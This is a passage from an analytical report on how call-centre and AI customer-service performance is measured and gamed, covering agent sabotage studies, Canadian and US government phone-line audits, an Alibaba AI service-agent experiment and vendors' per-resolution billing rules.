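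Agents also mistreat customers for reasons unrelated to any metric. In *Getting Even for Customer Mistreatment* (2008), Skarlicki, van Jaarsveld and Walker surveyed 358 customer service representatives and found more sabotage of customers among those whom customers had treated unfairly. *Bad bosses inspire employees to sabotage customers* (2015) describes later research by two of them, which found that agents may hang up on customers or misdirect their calls, and are more likely to retaliate if they think their boss is unfair. In a call log, hanging up or misdirecting a call in retaliation looks the same as doing it to game a metric.

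Agents can also close cases prematurely as revenge on customers, and removing handle time from the scorecard would not stop this. Kellogg Insight's *Customers Can Be Jerks. Here's Why Some Employees Retaliate* (2018) describes a survey of 135 call center employees in Taiwan, in which those who suffered more abuse felt more hostile, thought less of customers and sabotaged them more. On Kellogg Insight's podcast, Cynthia Wang, one of the researchers, gave the example of employees who say they have fixed something when they haven't.

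Larsen reports in *Customer Sabotage* that, in a study of 131 agents at a Chinese cell phone company, each agent spoke to about 75 people a day and deliberately sabotaged a customer about once every two days. That is about one customer in 150, so five random call reviews a month would have about a 3% chance of including a sabotaged call. Kellogg Insight cautions that people may play down their misdeeds in surveys, so any self-reported rate is probably too low. The figure also excludes shortcuts taken to meet a target.

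Larsen adds that the agents took revenge on a later customer, not the one who had abused them. This differs from the usual theory that people retaliate against whoever mistreated them, which Song and Park (2022) set out in *The Relationship Between Employees’ Daily Customer Injustice and Customer-Directed Sabotage*. If Larsen is right, a center that reviews calls from angry customers should also review the same agent's later calls.

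An online experiment by the Taiwan survey team tested a remedy. In it, 156 people edited text for a fictional client, who then insulted some of them. The insulted participants did worse work on the next task, unless they had watched a video about the company's commitment to ethics. A short video may do much less for an agent who takes abuse every day.

### Serving the customer at the cost of the score

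Some agents score badly because they work carefully. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 workers at the phone company BT and the outsourcing firm Teleperformance in 2022 and early 2023, 22 of them in the UK and 12 in Greece. They recruited workers by approaching them personally and through other interviewees and union contacts, so the sample may lean toward workers with complaints.

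One BT interviewee recalled an older agent who listened to the customer before starting on the work. This made him slower, and the company eventually managed him out. Another interviewee said that staying on a call that ran into his break lowered his schedule adherence. A Teleperformance worker in Greece said "you are meant to please the system" rather than help the caller. These accounts suggest that a center can lose agents who refuse to game its metrics, although Dencik and colleagues had no data on whether the slower agent solved more problems.

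Some of the same workers gamed the monitoring software, so more detailed monitoring had only given them another measure to fake. One in Greece described colleagues who put heavy objects on their keyboards, or moved the mouse every five or six minutes, to look busy while they did something else.

Automated scoring can also put an agent's score in conflict with good service. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* reports that some employers use AI assessments of calls, including predicted customer ratings, only for coaching, while others use them directly in performance evaluations. In a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 call center workers in the Communications Workers of America, most respondents said automated feedback made their work more stressful, according to *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* by Salaam, a member of the union. Agents also told the union that the scripts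 these systems enforce often suggest wrong solutions that may violate company policy, and that they can face discipline for following them. An agent who ignores such a prompt may protect the customer from a wrong solution but still lose points.

Agents don't always do what the software suggests. The 13 representatives interviewed for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) said they largely ignored the assistant's readings of customers' emotions. But the researchers had no logs to confirm this, and all 13 worked at the same center.

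Sean O'Brady, who studies call center work at McMaster University, warned in an interview for *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026) that managers can now search AI-generated transcripts for every error an agent makes and so find grounds to fire anyone they want. He also noted that AI systems take the simple calls and leave human agents with complicated calls and angry callers. If a center keeps its old handle-time target, agents will have to rush these harder cases to meet it.

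Agents take a risk when they discuss this in public. Jessica Lindsey, who worked for the outsourcing company Concentrix, says it fired her after she told Bloomberg about her experience with AI at work. The union CWA announced charges against the company. Agents who game their scores have even more reason to keep quiet, which may be why accounts of monitoring are easier to find than accounts of fooling an automated grader.

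The opportunity for gaming exists. The checklist in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* has an item on the customer's experience, which the agent passes if the customer shows no dissatisfaction at the end of the call. The first agent in the billing example, who promised that the double charge would drop off by itself, would probably pass, because her customer had no reason to be dissatisfied until two days later.

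## Public audits: reported service levels, test calls and recorded-call reviews

Private companies rarely let outsiders check how often their customers get bad service, but government agencies have less choice. Public auditors have examined the phone lines of the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) and the US Social Security Administration. They compared each agency's published figures with the underlying records, and in Canada they also called the CRA with test questions.

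### Calls that didn't count

The Canada Revenue Agency reported that 87% to 90% of callers in 2016–17 got through to a human agent or its automated phone service. *Call Centres—Canada Revenue Agency* (2017), by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, gives a success rate of 36%. The auditors analyzed all 53.5 million calls made over about a year to the agency's lines for individuals, businesses and benefits. The agency blocked 28.9 million of them with a busy signal or a message to call back later. Another 5.3 million reached the automated service but ended within a minute. The auditors counted only the remaining 19.3 million as answered.

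Blocking calls allowed the agency to meet its target of connecting callers to an agent within two minutes 75% to 80% of the time. When the average wait approached two minutes, staff at each center blocked new calls or sent them to the automated service. The agency's head, Bob Hamilton, described this to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (2017) as a trade-off. The old phone system couldn't announce expected wait times, so the agency gave some callers busy signals instead of leaving everyone on hold. The agency also told the auditors that callers preferred a busy signal to a long wait, but it had never asked them.

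Part of the gap between 90% and 36% arises because the agency counted callers and the auditors counted calls. Someone who gets three busy signals and then reaches an agent is one success out of one by the agency's method and one out of four by the auditors'. The calls came from 6.8 million phone numbers, or almost three answered calls per number, so well over 36% of people probably got through eventually. But they typically had to try three or four times a week, and the agency's figure left out the failed attempts.

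The agency also counted every call that reached the automated service as a success, however short. By its own analysis, three quarters of the callers it sent there hung up before hearing the main menu.

A new phone system in 2018 nearly eliminated busy signals for callers to the Canada Revenue Agency. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes what replaced them.

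| | March 2016 to March 2017 | April 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 53.5 million | 32.2 million |
| Reached a human agent | 32% | 32% |
| Went to the automated service | 14% | 44% |
| Caller hung up first | Not listed separately | 24% |
| Blocked | 54% | Under 1% |

The share of calls that reached an agent was the same in 2024–25 as in the year before. The number of calls that the agency "deflected", or sent to the automated service without offering an agent, rose from 1.4 million to 8.6 million. In April 2025 alone, it deflected over 4 million more. Deflecting calls also raises containment.

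This is harder to call gaming than the earlier blocking, because the agency missed its target anyway. In 2019 it had lowered its standard to answering 65% of calls within 15 minutes, and in 2024–25 it answered 18% within that time. The simplest explanation is that it had 22% fewer agents and 30% more calls than a year earlier.

The agency then added about 1,250 agents. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) reports that the share of "unique callers" served rose from 35% to over 80%. This measure again counts people instead of calls. The agency gets 25 to 32 million calls a year from 16 to 17 million callers, so if each caller served got through once, serving 80% of callers would mean answering only about half of calls. The improvement is probably real, since the agency used the same measure before and after, but the figure isn't comparable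 with the auditors' 32%. Complaints about the agency still rose 27% in 2025–26, according to Niari's *Ombudsperson flags rising frustration with CRA services in new report* (2026), though that year includes the months before the new agents arrived.

### A wait that counts as zero

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) publishes an "average speed of answer" for its national phone line, and Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the figure. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) recalculated the figures for October 2024 to September 2025 and found them accurate. It also explained how the agency counts callbacks. When callers would have to wait more than five minutes, the agency offers to call them back. If they accept at once, the agency records their wait as zero, however long the callback takes.

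Of the callers who reached a Social Security Administration employee, 23.8 million did so by callback and 9.3 million by holding. Those who held waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Counting each callback as a zero-minute wait gives an overall average of about 17 minutes, close to the agency's published average of about 15. Callbacks took 109 minutes on average, and including those waits raises the overall average to about 95 minutes. The published average describes almost no caller's experience, although 95 minutes exaggerates the burden because waiting for a callback is much less unpleasant than listening to hold music.

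| Month | Published speed of answer | Average wait on hold | Average wait for a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes | 109 minutes |
| January 2025 | 30 minutes | 100 minutes | 152 minutes |
| September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 62 minutes |

An average calculated this way can fall even if nobody gets through sooner. For example, if callers who hold always wait an hour, and the share who take a callback rises from 72% to 86%, the published figure halves. In 2025, waits on hold and for callbacks both fell sharply too, so the agency was right that service had improved. But the published figure still made waits look much shorter than they were, as its critics said.

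The averages also leave out about 25 million calls that ended without service. Some callers gave up or got a busy message, and others missed their callback. The agency also canceled any callbacks it hadn't made by the end of the day.

In March 2025 the Social Security Administration's website showed the average waits on hold and for a callback. By July the agency had removed both. Nextgov reports that Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers the agency changed the metrics to avoid discouraging people from calling. This is a legitimate worry, but the agency then mislabeled the remaining figure. Its *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) calls the figure the "average wait time" and says that it fell to 7 minutes in September.

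Warren's staff had checked the figure by making test calls, refusing the callback and timing how long it took to reach an employee. They waited an average of 105 minutes, although many of their calls dropped. The agency's records for that month, June 2025, show that callers who held waited an average of 64.5 minutes, while the published speed of answer was 13.3 minutes. The test calls overstated the wait by about 40 minutes, perhaps because the staff made too few calls or called at busy times. The calls still showed that the published figure left something out, but measuring how much required the agency's own records.

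The agency reported further gains in 2026, but it measured them against different figures for fiscal 2024. In May, the Social Security Administration (2026) compared a wait of 6.6 minutes with 42 minutes in fiscal 2024. In August, the Social Security Administration (2026) compared 0.6 minutes in July with 34 minutes in fiscal 2024. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports an average of 5.6 minutes for fiscal 2026, down from 28 in fiscal 2024. The inspector general's report gives 42 minutes as the average for the worst month of fiscal 2024. Measured from the full-year average of 28 minutes, the reduction announced in May was 76%, not 84%.

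All of these are large improvements. But an average wait of 0.6 minutes could mean that hardly anyone waits, or that nine in ten callers take a callback and the rest hold for six minutes, and only the callback figures would show which is true.

Critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) argue that the Social Security Administration's gains came partly from temporarily moving staff, which shifts delays elsewhere. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the phones, and the speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 that month. The inspector general didn't check whether the employees' usual work suffered. The agency says waits at field offices fell too.

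### Callers who never reached a person

The agency also reported that it served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, 65% more than the year before. Automation accounts for all of that growth. It handled about 35 million calls, up from about 3.6 million the year before (around 300,000 a month). Subtracting those calls from the totals suggests that employees served about 33 million callers, down from 37 million.

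The rise is probably overstated. Until April 2025 the agency counted each response that a caller got from the automated system, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about office locations counted twice. The inspector general considers the count accurate only from May and didn't audit the 2024 figures.

Nobody knows how many of these callers got the help they needed. In a post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue at first contact, but only callers who spoke to an employee could take the survey. The rest could leave feedback on the agency's website. The agency's best evidence on resolution therefore came from calls handled by employees, the half of its service that was shrinking. A caller who heard an irrelevant answer and gave up would apparently count as served.

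### Three checks on the same agency's answers

Waiting times can be measured automatically, but someone has to judge whether an answer was right. In 2025 the Canadian auditors did this in three ways. They made 167 test calls to the CRA, asking general questions to which they knew the answers. They listened to 153 recordings of real calls, which let them also check answers about particular taxpayers' accounts. And they rescored the calls in 51 of the agency's own recorded-call reviews.

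| Check | Individual taxes | Benefits | Business taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test calls, general questions: accurate | 17% | 56% | 54% |
| Recorded calls, general questions: accurate | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Recorded calls, account questions: accurate | 93% | 98% | 71% |
| Agency's reviews: accurate and complete | 87% | 80% | 100% |
| Same reviews, re-scored: accurate | 84% | 80% | 90% |
| Same reviews, re-scored: complete | 74% | 60% | 50% |

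The 17% and 93% rates are for the same type of tax but different kinds of questions. An account question might be about the status of an application or an error code on the agency's website. Nearly half of the account questions were about trouble with the online portal, where the caller finds out at once if the agent's fix fails. A general question might be about who is eligible for a credit, which requires the agent to know the rule or find it.

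In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*, the Canada Revenue Agency stressed that general questions make up only about 20% of the calls that agents answer. It added that the auditors had confirmed a high degree of accuracy for "personal account calls". That is correct but leaves out businesses, which got wrong answers to about three in ten account questions.

The test calls and the recorded general calls also differ in their mix of questions. Every test call was about tax, while real callers also ask easy things, such as how to contact another part of the agency. For individual taxes, though, the recordings can't establish that agents did better with real callers. The published percentages imply that 43 of the 51 recorded calls were about accounts and only 8 were general. Agents answered four of those eight correctly, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere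 from 16% to 84%. When the three areas are combined, agents gave accurate answers in about three quarters of the 30 or so recorded general calls but only about 42% of the test calls, a gap too large to be luck.

### How much fifty calls can establish

The agency objected that only 50 of the test calls were about individual taxes. Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the agency, told a parliamentary committee that 167 calls were not the best sample when the agency gets 30 million a year, according to Medicine Hat News (2025). But the precision of a random sample depends on how many calls it contains and hardly at all on how many the center receives. With 50 calls and 17% accuracy, the true rate for the same questions is probably between 9% and 30%. That range is wide, but even at 30%, most answers would be inaccurate.

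The choice of questions matters more than the number of calls. The auditors report asking "a maximum of 5 questions", and if that means five in all, one or two hard ones could account for much of the result. In the 2017 audit, which used 17 questions, agents on the individual line answered 36% of questions incorrectly. On the question of when interest would start on a tax assessment, 84% of the answers were wrong. The 17% figure is therefore a fair estimate for the questions the auditors chose, but not for everything people ask about their taxes. It also doesn't show that agents have become worse since 2017.

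The agency responded to the small sample by pointing to its own reviews of more than 100,000 recordings a year, which it said showed 92% accuracy for 2025–26. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) gives 94% for the year before. With 100,000 reviews, the margin of error from sampling is about 0.2 percentage points, but a larger sample doesn't correct for reviewers who mark wrong answers as correct.

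The auditors' results suggest a lower accuracy rate than the agency's 94%. If a fifth of calls are general, and each type of tax is weighted by the number of calls agents answered, the recordings imply that about 83% of answers were accurate. Using the test calls for the general fifth lowers this to about 77%. Both estimates are rough, with a margin of perhaps seven points from the account questions alone, but neither fits easily with 94%. The agency is right that most callers get a correct answer, but it probably underestimates how many don't.

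Lenient scoring explains part of this. The drop from 87% to 84% for individual taxes is a difference of one call, because the percentages imply that the auditors re-scored 31 reviews in that area and 10 in each of the others. The auditors and the agency's reviewers nearly agreed on accuracy but not on completeness. The reviewers had passed 45 of the 51 calls as both accurate and complete, while the auditors found only 34 complete. In one case, the reviewer had checked only one of the agent's answers and marked the call as accurate, although the other answers were wrong.

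An incomplete answer is easy to miss in a recording because the reviewer has to notice something that nobody said. In the billing example, an agent who correctly explained how refunds work but didn't mention that the customer must request one would sound competent. In a test call, the auditor can check the answer against a list of what it should contain. But an auditor without a real account can't test account questions, which are about 80% of the CRA's calls. A center therefore needs both methods, and someone from outside the review team should re-score some of its reviews. Test calls should be based on the questions customers actually ask, or their results will mostly reflect the auditors' choice of questions.

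### When agents know that someone is listening

In 2017 the CRA couldn't record calls, so it monitored them live. Usually a "certified listener" sat beside the agent and heard both sides of the conversation. The agency also had agents phone each other anonymously with general questions, but agents told the auditors that they often recognized a colleague's voice, and in many cases the phone display identified a testing line. Remote listening, which agents couldn't detect, was possible at only three of the nine centers. Agents had to volunteer for it, and the agency tested an average of 11% of them that way.

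The agency's monitoring program found errors in 6% or 7% of calls. The auditors found errors in 29% of their 255 test calls, and a business group found them in 24% of its tests in 2013 and 31% in 2017. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada suggested that agents who knew about the monitoring may have changed their behavior. Hamilton conceded to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that sitting beside someone could influence how they handle the call.

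Announced monitoring could plausibly explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The listeners heard whatever customers asked, while the test callers asked only general questions, which are harder. The agency's later results suggest that announced monitoring wasn't the main problem. The agency now scores recordings, and agents presumably can't tell which ones will be reviewed, yet its own reviews found a 6% error rate in 2024–25, the same as in 2016. Training and phone systems also changed in those years, so agents could have made fewer errors while better monitoring caught more of them. The simpler explanation is that easy questions and lenient scoring kept the figure low in both periods.

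Sitting beside an agent also limits deterrence, because the agent knows exactly which calls are being audited. The listeners heard at least six calls per agent each quarter, and the agent could expect almost none of her other calls to be checked. Unannounced checks avoid this problem, provided that the agent hears about the results afterwards, as the fundraisers did after their callback audits.

### A scorecard with nine points for the right answer

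The 2025 audit also published the scorecard by which the CRA evaluates its agents.

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Average handle time | 22.5% |
| Schedule adherence | 22.5% |
| Verifying the caller's identity | 11.25% |
| Communication | 11.25% |
| Agent's behavior | 10% |
| Completeness and accuracy of the answer | 9% |
| Action and process | 6.75% |
| Policy and procedure | 6.75% |

Member of Parliament Sébastien Lemire complained that an agent could pass the evaluation without giving correct answers, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #11 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. An official, Melanie Serjak, replied that quality counts for 45%. Both were right, because the 45 points for quality of service cover more than accuracy, and an agent who was always wrong but otherwise perfect would still score 91 out of 100.

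The weights also make it risky for agents to look things up. Suppose an agent who gets half her reviewed answers right could get 90% right by checking the rules while the caller holds. If the agency awards accuracy points in proportion, she gains 3.6 points. But if she loses more than a sixth of her handle-time points because her calls are longer, her total score falls. This is the imbalance that Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about in their model.

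Schedule adherence also creates administrative work. Agents had to keep taking calls until one minute before a break and report any call that delayed the break by 15 minutes or more. Supervisors had to email schedule changes to the team that controls call traffic, which received more than 180,000 such emails from January 2024 to March 2025, or about 12,000 a month.

None of this proves that the weights caused the wrong answers, because the auditors describe one scorecard for agents who answer calls and have no group with different weights to compare. If the scorecard applies equally to every call, it can't by itself explain why agents got 93% of individual account questions right and a much smaller share of general ones. Agents' knowledge and tools could explain that gap better. In 2017, agents on the individual line had to search about 29 applications for answers. When they referred a call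 to a colleague, it was usually because nobody had trained them to answer it.

Call lengths are mixed evidence on whether agents rushed. Average handle time rose from about 10 minutes in 2019–20 to 16 in 2024–25, so agents as a group weren't keeping calls short, though longer identity checks and harder questions could have hidden some rushing. In the test calls, hold times averaged three minutes on individual taxes, where agents gave the worst answers, and five or six minutes on the other lines. Agents answering individual tax questions may have skipped a search to save time, or they may have been confident and wrong, which isn't gaming.

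The agency could find out by giving accuracy more weight at only some of its eight centers and making the same test calls to all of them. Instead, it promised to finish reviewing the whole evaluation system by September 2026, with more emphasis on accuracy and completeness. But the briefing notes for its October 2025 parliamentary hearing still list "faster call handle times" among the signs that its improvement plan is working.

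### Reviews that agents barely heard about

The CRA reviewed more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25, up from almost 20,000 in 2023–24. Its staff spent over 130,000 hours on the reviews, which led to 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training. That was about one minute for each hour of reviewing, and less than 30 minutes per agent for the year.

The feedback agents received was often a website link or a brief note. The auditors couldn't confirm that anyone acted on the more specific feedback. They also found that when a reviewer discovered a wrong answer, the agency didn't correct it with the caller. A taxpayer could therefore file a return based on the wrong answer months after the agency had identified the error.

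In July 2025 the agency cut its reviews from eight per agent a month to five to save money. The cut matters less for errors this common than for rare ones such as hang-ups. If an agent answers one call in six wrongly, a reviewer who checks five random calls has a 60% chance of finding a wrong answer, provided the reviewer can recognize it. A center with a fixed budget would do better to spend some of its review hours telling agents what the reviewers found.

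The agency's 2026 update describes a better design, in which several evaluators review each agent, team leaders don't assess their own teams, and agents get timely written feedback. This takes the scoring away from supervisors who benefit from good numbers, though the evaluators still work for the agency whose accuracy they measure.

The agency's satisfaction survey found that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it included only callers who had reached an agent, and two thirds of calls never reached one. Some of those surveyed also wouldn't have known yet that the answer they got was wrong. The survey covered fewer than 2% of answered calls, but the sample was probably large enough, since even 1% would be about 100,000 calls. Complaints about the contact centers' service rose by 145% over three years, to 4,104. That is still only one for every 2,500 answered calls, so complaints are no better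 as a measure of how often service fails.

### Six questions for a chatbot

The auditors also put six tax questions to Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website in 2025, and to other publicly available AI tools. Charlie answered two correctly, and the other tools answered five. According to CJME, a Canadian radio station, Auditor General Karen Hogan said Charlie, at 33%, was a little more accurate than an agent asked about personal taxes.

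The test is too small to support that. With two right answers out of six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%, and even the gap between Charlie and the other tools could be due to chance. Only two of the six questions were about individual taxes, so the comparison with the human agents' 17% also mixes different subjects. The agency has since promoted a newer generative AI chatbot, to which the result doesn't apply.

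A fair comparison would ask human agents and the chatbot the same questions, in the proportions that real callers ask them, and score both against the same list of what a full answer contains. Testing the chatbot would be quick. The 150 test calls to the CRA's main lines took an average of 50 minutes each, mostly waiting, while a chatbot can answer hundreds of questions in that time.

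## AI service agents in operation

Test questions can show whether an AI service agent knows the rules, but not how customers with real problems fare. To test that, Alibaba randomly divided 647 Taobao service workers into two groups by employee ID in August 2024. For the first two weeks, neither group used the AI. From August 15 to 31, one group of 302 workers supervised an AI service agent on chats that Alibaba classed as simple enough for it, and handled their other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves all month.

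### Faster chats and lower ratings

Wang and colleagues analyzed the 680,676 chats from that month. Only 5.8% were AI-eligible, but Alibaba labeled those chats in both groups, so the researchers could compare eligible chats with and without the AI.

| Chats | Length | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible | 15% shorter | +2.3 points (may be chance) | −0.41 |
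| All others | 2% shorter | +0.2 points (may be chance) | +0.09 |
| Together | 3% shorter | +0.3 points (may be chance) | +0.06 (may be chance) |

The AI dealt with so few of the chats that the average does not show the fall in ratings. A manager who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the AI saved time without lowering ratings.

The paper concludes that the AI had little effect on repeat contact, but for AI-eligible chats the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five points. The rise was statistically significant when the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, so some increase in repeat contact is more likely than none.

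Workers with the AI got slightly better ratings on the chats they still handled themselves. They switched between conversations less often, which suggests that the AI freed some of their attention. Their pay also gave them a reason to focus that attention on ordinary chats, because the quality coefficient applied to those but not to AI-eligible ones. Workers without the AI had no freed attention to redirect, but the same pay rule seems to have applied to them, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

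### When the worker took over

The AI started 11,069 chats. A monitoring algorithm called in the supervising worker if the AI reached its limits or the customer seemed frustrated, and the worker could also step in sooner. To compare outcomes for each kind of chat, Wang and colleagues matched these chats with similar ones that workers had handled without the AI, using 12 characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker.

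| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reached its limits, algorithm called the worker | 44% | 21% longer | +0.4 points (may be chance) | −0.01 (may be chance) |
| Customer was frustrated, algorithm called the worker | 9% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in early | 12% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
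| AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | −0.6 points (may be chance) | −0.86 |

The paper reports a 64.6% time saving for the last group, but that figure is on a logarithmic scale and equals a drop of about 48%.

These comparisons are weaker than the randomized ones because the pairing can't account for anything that developed during the conversation. The second row compares the AI's most frustrated customers with an ordinary mix of the workers' customers, so it probably exaggerates the harm. The bias in the last row should favor the AI, since that row compares chats that raised no alarm with a mix that includes difficult ones. Ratings for the chats without alarms still fell almost as far as those of the frustrated customers. The repeat-contact figure for these chats is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI as good as the workers should have had fewer customers return from its smoothest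 chats than the workers had from their ordinary mix.

Customers the AI served alone were no more likely to come back, so Wang and colleagues think ratings fell because the AI communicated differently. This explanation is plausible, but only about one in six of these customers left a rating.

The algorithm usually called a worker to a frustrated customer late in the chat. The worker then sent about nine messages, compared with ten after other takeovers, and did less to seek information or propose solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats they thought they couldn't save. But a worker who joins late may also have less left to ask, and workers were paid a flat rate per chat, so they earned nothing extra for winning back an angry customer. The data don't separate these explanations.

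The better results from early takeovers have a similar weakness, because workers chose when to step in and may have picked customers they could help. Alibaba could test whether earlier takeovers help by having the algorithm alert workers sooner in a random half of chats.

Containment would have been a poor measure of this system's performance. It would have counted 35% of the AI's chats as successes and the rest as failures. Yet customers whose chats the AI passed to a person for technical reasons were as satisfied as those a person served from the start. If each group's change in ratings is weighted by its share of chats, roughly two thirds of the overall fall came from the chats counted as successes.

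A containment target would also have discouraged workers from stepping in early. If they had never stepped in early, containment could have reached at most 47%, and some of those customers would probably have had to come back.

Chats the AI finished alone took about half as long and produced no detectable rise in repeat contact, which favors containment. A company that cares mainly about cost might accept the lower ratings. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2024 and would presumably need help less often, which makes the quality of the contained chats matter more. Alibaba gave the AI to all its workers on September 1, the day after the experiment ended and before the seven-day window for repeat contacts had closed for the last week of chats.

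### What vendors charge for

Many companies buy an AI service agent from a software vendor and pay a fee for each resolution. The vendor's definition of a resolution therefore affects the company's bill as well as its statistics. The main difficulty in defining one is deciding whether a customer who stops replying has had their problem resolved.

Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, charges $0.99 per "outcome". An outcome counts when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. After 24 hours of silence, Fin assumes it solved the problem. Fin states on its help page that a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer counts as a resolution, and it advises buyers to set rules that send such customers to a person sooner. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Fin removes the charge.

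Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the chat. If the model judges that the AI solved the problem, Zendesk calls the chat a "verified resolution" and deducts it from the buyer's prepaid allowance. If not, the chat becomes a "contained resolution", which is free.

Salesforce charges $2 per resolution. Prasad Raje, a Salesforce executive, explained to Martin in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* what counts as one. The conversation must have at least two turns, the customer's last feedback must not be negative, and the customer must not have asked for a person. If the customer goes silent, the conversation counts as resolved after two hours in a text chat or ten minutes on the phone.

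| Vendor | Fee | Silence counts as solved after | Does a model check? | If the customer returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours | Not required | Fee removed, if she uses the same conversation |
| Zendesk | Drawn from an allowance | 72 hours | Yes | No fee for the first visit, if she returns within 72 hours |
| Salesforce | $2 | 2 hours, or 10 minutes by phone | No, fixed rules decide | The first conversation alone decides |
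| Atlassian | Free for now | No set period | Yes | Each conversation counts at most once |

The last row comes from Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*. Atlassian, another software company, plans to charge per resolution later.

All three vendors that charge a fee generally earn nothing when a customer asks to speak to a person. This gives them a reason to improve their AI, but also to make asking harder. The fee rules are not evidence that any vendor makes asking harder, and the buyer controls many of the settings.

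Fin charges $0.99 when it completes a buyer-written procedure that ends by handing the customer to a person, but nothing when it hands the customer over under the buyer's general escalation rules. The customer may notice no difference, so a buyer should check whether its staff have put the hand-off instruction in a procedure or in the escalation rules.

### One abandoned chat under four rules

Suppose the customer whose phone company charged her twice tries the company's chat first, on a Monday. The AI asks for her account number and the month, then tells her that the second charge is a temporary hold that will disappear within five business days, and she closes the window. But the charge is a real payment. It is still there a week later, so she phones the company and reaches a human agent.

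Under Salesforce's rule, the chat becomes a resolution at 11 a.m. on Monday and costs the phone company $2. Under Fin's rule, it becomes one at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and costs $0.99. Fin would remove the fee if she reopened the chat, but its published rule doesn't cover a phone call.

Zendesk's model evaluates the chat on Thursday, before next week's bill is available. The chat contains a clear answer and no complaint, so the model could easily pass it, and the phone company would then pay for a verified resolution. If the model fails the chat, the company pays nothing. Atlassian's model would have the same difficulty, although a mistake there doesn't yet cost the buyer anything.

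The fee is small next to the cost of the phone call that follows. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, the human agent's 12 minutes cost $6. The phone company pays for both and still records the chat as a success.

If the AI had asked for the month and the customer had left without replying, Fin wouldn't have charged, because the AI's last message was a question, not an answer. Salesforce could still have charged, because its rule, as Raje describes it, depends on the number of turns, feedback, requests for a person and elapsed time. When a customer leaves without replying, Fin's rule therefore allows a charge for a confident wrong answer but not for an honest request for more information.

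When Salesforce announced the product, it promised that buyers would pay nothing if a customer "walks away unhappy". Martin asked Raje whether a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor counts as a success. Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer closed a tab or what she did next. Salesforce can keep its promise only for customers who show they are unhappy before they leave.

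Many customers leave once they have their answer, so it would also be wrong to treat every silent customer as a failure. A model check helps to the extent that it can tell solved chats from unsolved ones. Suppose 1,000 customers go silent, 800 of them with their problem solved. If the model passes 95% of the solved chats and half of the unsolved ones, the buyer pays for 860 resolutions, of which 100 are false. Without the check, it would pay for 200 false ones. The false resolutions that still pass are the most convincing wrong answers, which a person reading the transcript would probably miss as well.

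A buyer can find these errors by calling back a random sample of silent customers after a delay. It could also negotiate a fee that it owes only if the customer doesn't return through any channel before, say, her next bill. The company's own records would often be enough to identify an error, since they show whether anyone refunded the second payment.

### Disputes over the count

Buyers have disputed a vendor's practice of counting silence as a resolution. In the comments on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one buyer described a test on about 100 real requests under the company's older rules. The buyer wrote that about 30% of the requests counted as automated resolutions had not been resolved automatically. In one pattern, a customer looked at a suggested help article and then waited over the weekend for a human agent, who replied on Monday, more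 than 72 hours later. By then the system had recorded an automated resolution because nobody had written anything in the meantime.

In that case, it was the company that hadn't replied. Zendesk's rule counted such an email as resolved if the customer had clicked on the article and neither she nor a human agent had replied within 72 hours. In the same discussion, Zendesk agreed that buyers shouldn't pay when its AI doesn't solve the problem, said its accuracy was the best in the industry, and pointed buyers to settings that limit their usage. The written rule clearly allowed the error, though one buyer's count on 100 requests can't establish how common it was.

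In May 2026, Zendesk stopped charging for one type of automatic reply that had also counted after 72 hours without a response. But it broadened what counts toward its reported success rate. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the "automated resolution rate" used to include only verified resolutions and now includes contained ones too.

Suppose an AI service agent has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified, 200 are contained and 400 end in some other way. Its rate rises from 40% under the old formula to 60% under the new one, although it helped no more customers. The 200 contained conversations include some in which Zendesk's own model could not confirm that the customer got what she needed. Zendesk told buyers to expect the increase, and it shows verified and contained conversations separately. It also applied the new definitions to up to two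 years of past data. A manager who compares this year's dashboard with last year's printed report could still mistake the increase for an improvement in service.

This also weakens two marketing claims on Zendesk's site, where an executive wrote that the company doesn't count "deflections as victories" and that buyers never pay for abandoned chats. The first claim no longer fits the headline rate, and the second is true only when the model detects that the customer gave up.

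### Three reasons for high containment

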